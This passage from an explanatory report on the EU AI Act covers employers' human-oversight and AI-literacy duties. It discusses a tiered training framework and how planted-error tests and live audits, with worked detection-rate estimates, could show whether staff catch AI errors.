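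The oversight rules also leave out much of the work in call centres and content moderation. Ordinary moderation classifiers and call transcription are not on the high-risk list, so Article 4 is the more relevant rule for staff who use them. Emotion recognition is among the high-risk examples in the European Commission's *AI Act*, so a European call centre whose software infers customers' moods from their voices would probably need to oversee that feature properly.

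Technical standards could eventually define good oversight in more detail, and a provider that follows an official EU standard is presumed to comply with the law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

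### How could an employer prove that staff catch errors?

In *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace*, Velasco, Pal and Schneider (2026) propose that employers match training, and the proof of it, to what each person does with AI. The requirements are arranged in tiers, and people in a higher tier must also meet the requirements of the tiers below.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | What they should know | Proof |
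|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Everyone, including contractors | What AI is, which systems the organisation uses, and general risks such as invented facts | A record of awareness training |
| Operational | People whose jobs require an AI system | How that system fails, how to check its outputs and when to ask for help | Records of training on that system, with reasons for the choice |
| Oversight | People who operate or oversee high-risk systems | How to recognise faults and bias in that system, and when to override it | A documented assessment of competence, repeated every year or when the system changes |

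This approach separates general awareness from competence with a particular system, and requires an assessment only for the top tier. A nurse who acts on a high-risk sepsis model would be in that tier, while a call-centre worker who corrects transcripts would need training on the system but no test. It makes sense to repeat the assessment after an update, because a new version may fail in different ways.

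Velasco and colleagues say there is no published evidence that any AI literacy programme does what Article 4 originally required. They advise against certificates for now, because certificates without a valid test would only encourage box-ticking. They want governments to commission a way of measuring whether training improves understanding. That would be useful, but a worker can understand a system well and still miss its errors, so the test for the top tier should measure error detection itself.

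Employers tend to have weaker evidence than this. According to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, many teams assume that an organisational chart proves they have arranged oversight. A chart shows who is responsible, and a training record shows who attended. A log of overrides shows that staff sometimes reject outputs, but not whether they reject the right ones. The Romanian hospital's audit of its nurses has the same weakness.

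A regulator could reasonably ask employers to test staff under normal time pressure, with planted errors mixed among correct outputs at a realistic rate. The results should include the share of errors that staff caught and the share of correct outputs they rejected. Suppose 30 nurses each review 100 outputs, 10 of which are wrong, and together they catch 180 of the 300 errors. The team's true detection rate is then probably between about 54% and 66%, or a somewhat wider range if the nurses differ a lot. But for one nurse who caught 6 of 10 errors, the true rate could be anywhere from 26% to 88%. A test of this size can therefore show how a team performs, but it is a poor basis for certifying or disciplining an individual.

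The employer could also audit live work, which would include errors that nobody thought to plant. Imagine that staff handle 10,000 outputs in a month, 200 of them wrong. They reject 120 of the wrong ones and 490 of the right ones, and accept the other 9,390. An auditor who reviews all 610 rejections will find the 120 errors that staff caught. If the auditor also reviews a random 500 of the accepted outputs, about 4 will be wrong. From those 4, the auditor would estimate that staff missed about 75 errors in total, but the true number could be from about 20 to 190. Staff could therefore have caught as few as 38% of the errors or as many as 85%.

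Auditing more of the accepted outputs, or combining results from several months, would narrow that range. The auditor should judge each case before seeing what the tool and the worker decided, or the auditor could repeat their mistakes. More than one expert should review each case in areas where experts often disagree, such as clinical decisions and hate speech.

Neither method shows whether anyone acts on what staff notice. To find out, a regulator could ask for records of a few known faults, showing when a worker first reported each one, who looked into it, and how long the tool kept producing the same error. If reports go unanswered, as many did in Allegheny, the tool could fail to improve even if staff pass every test.
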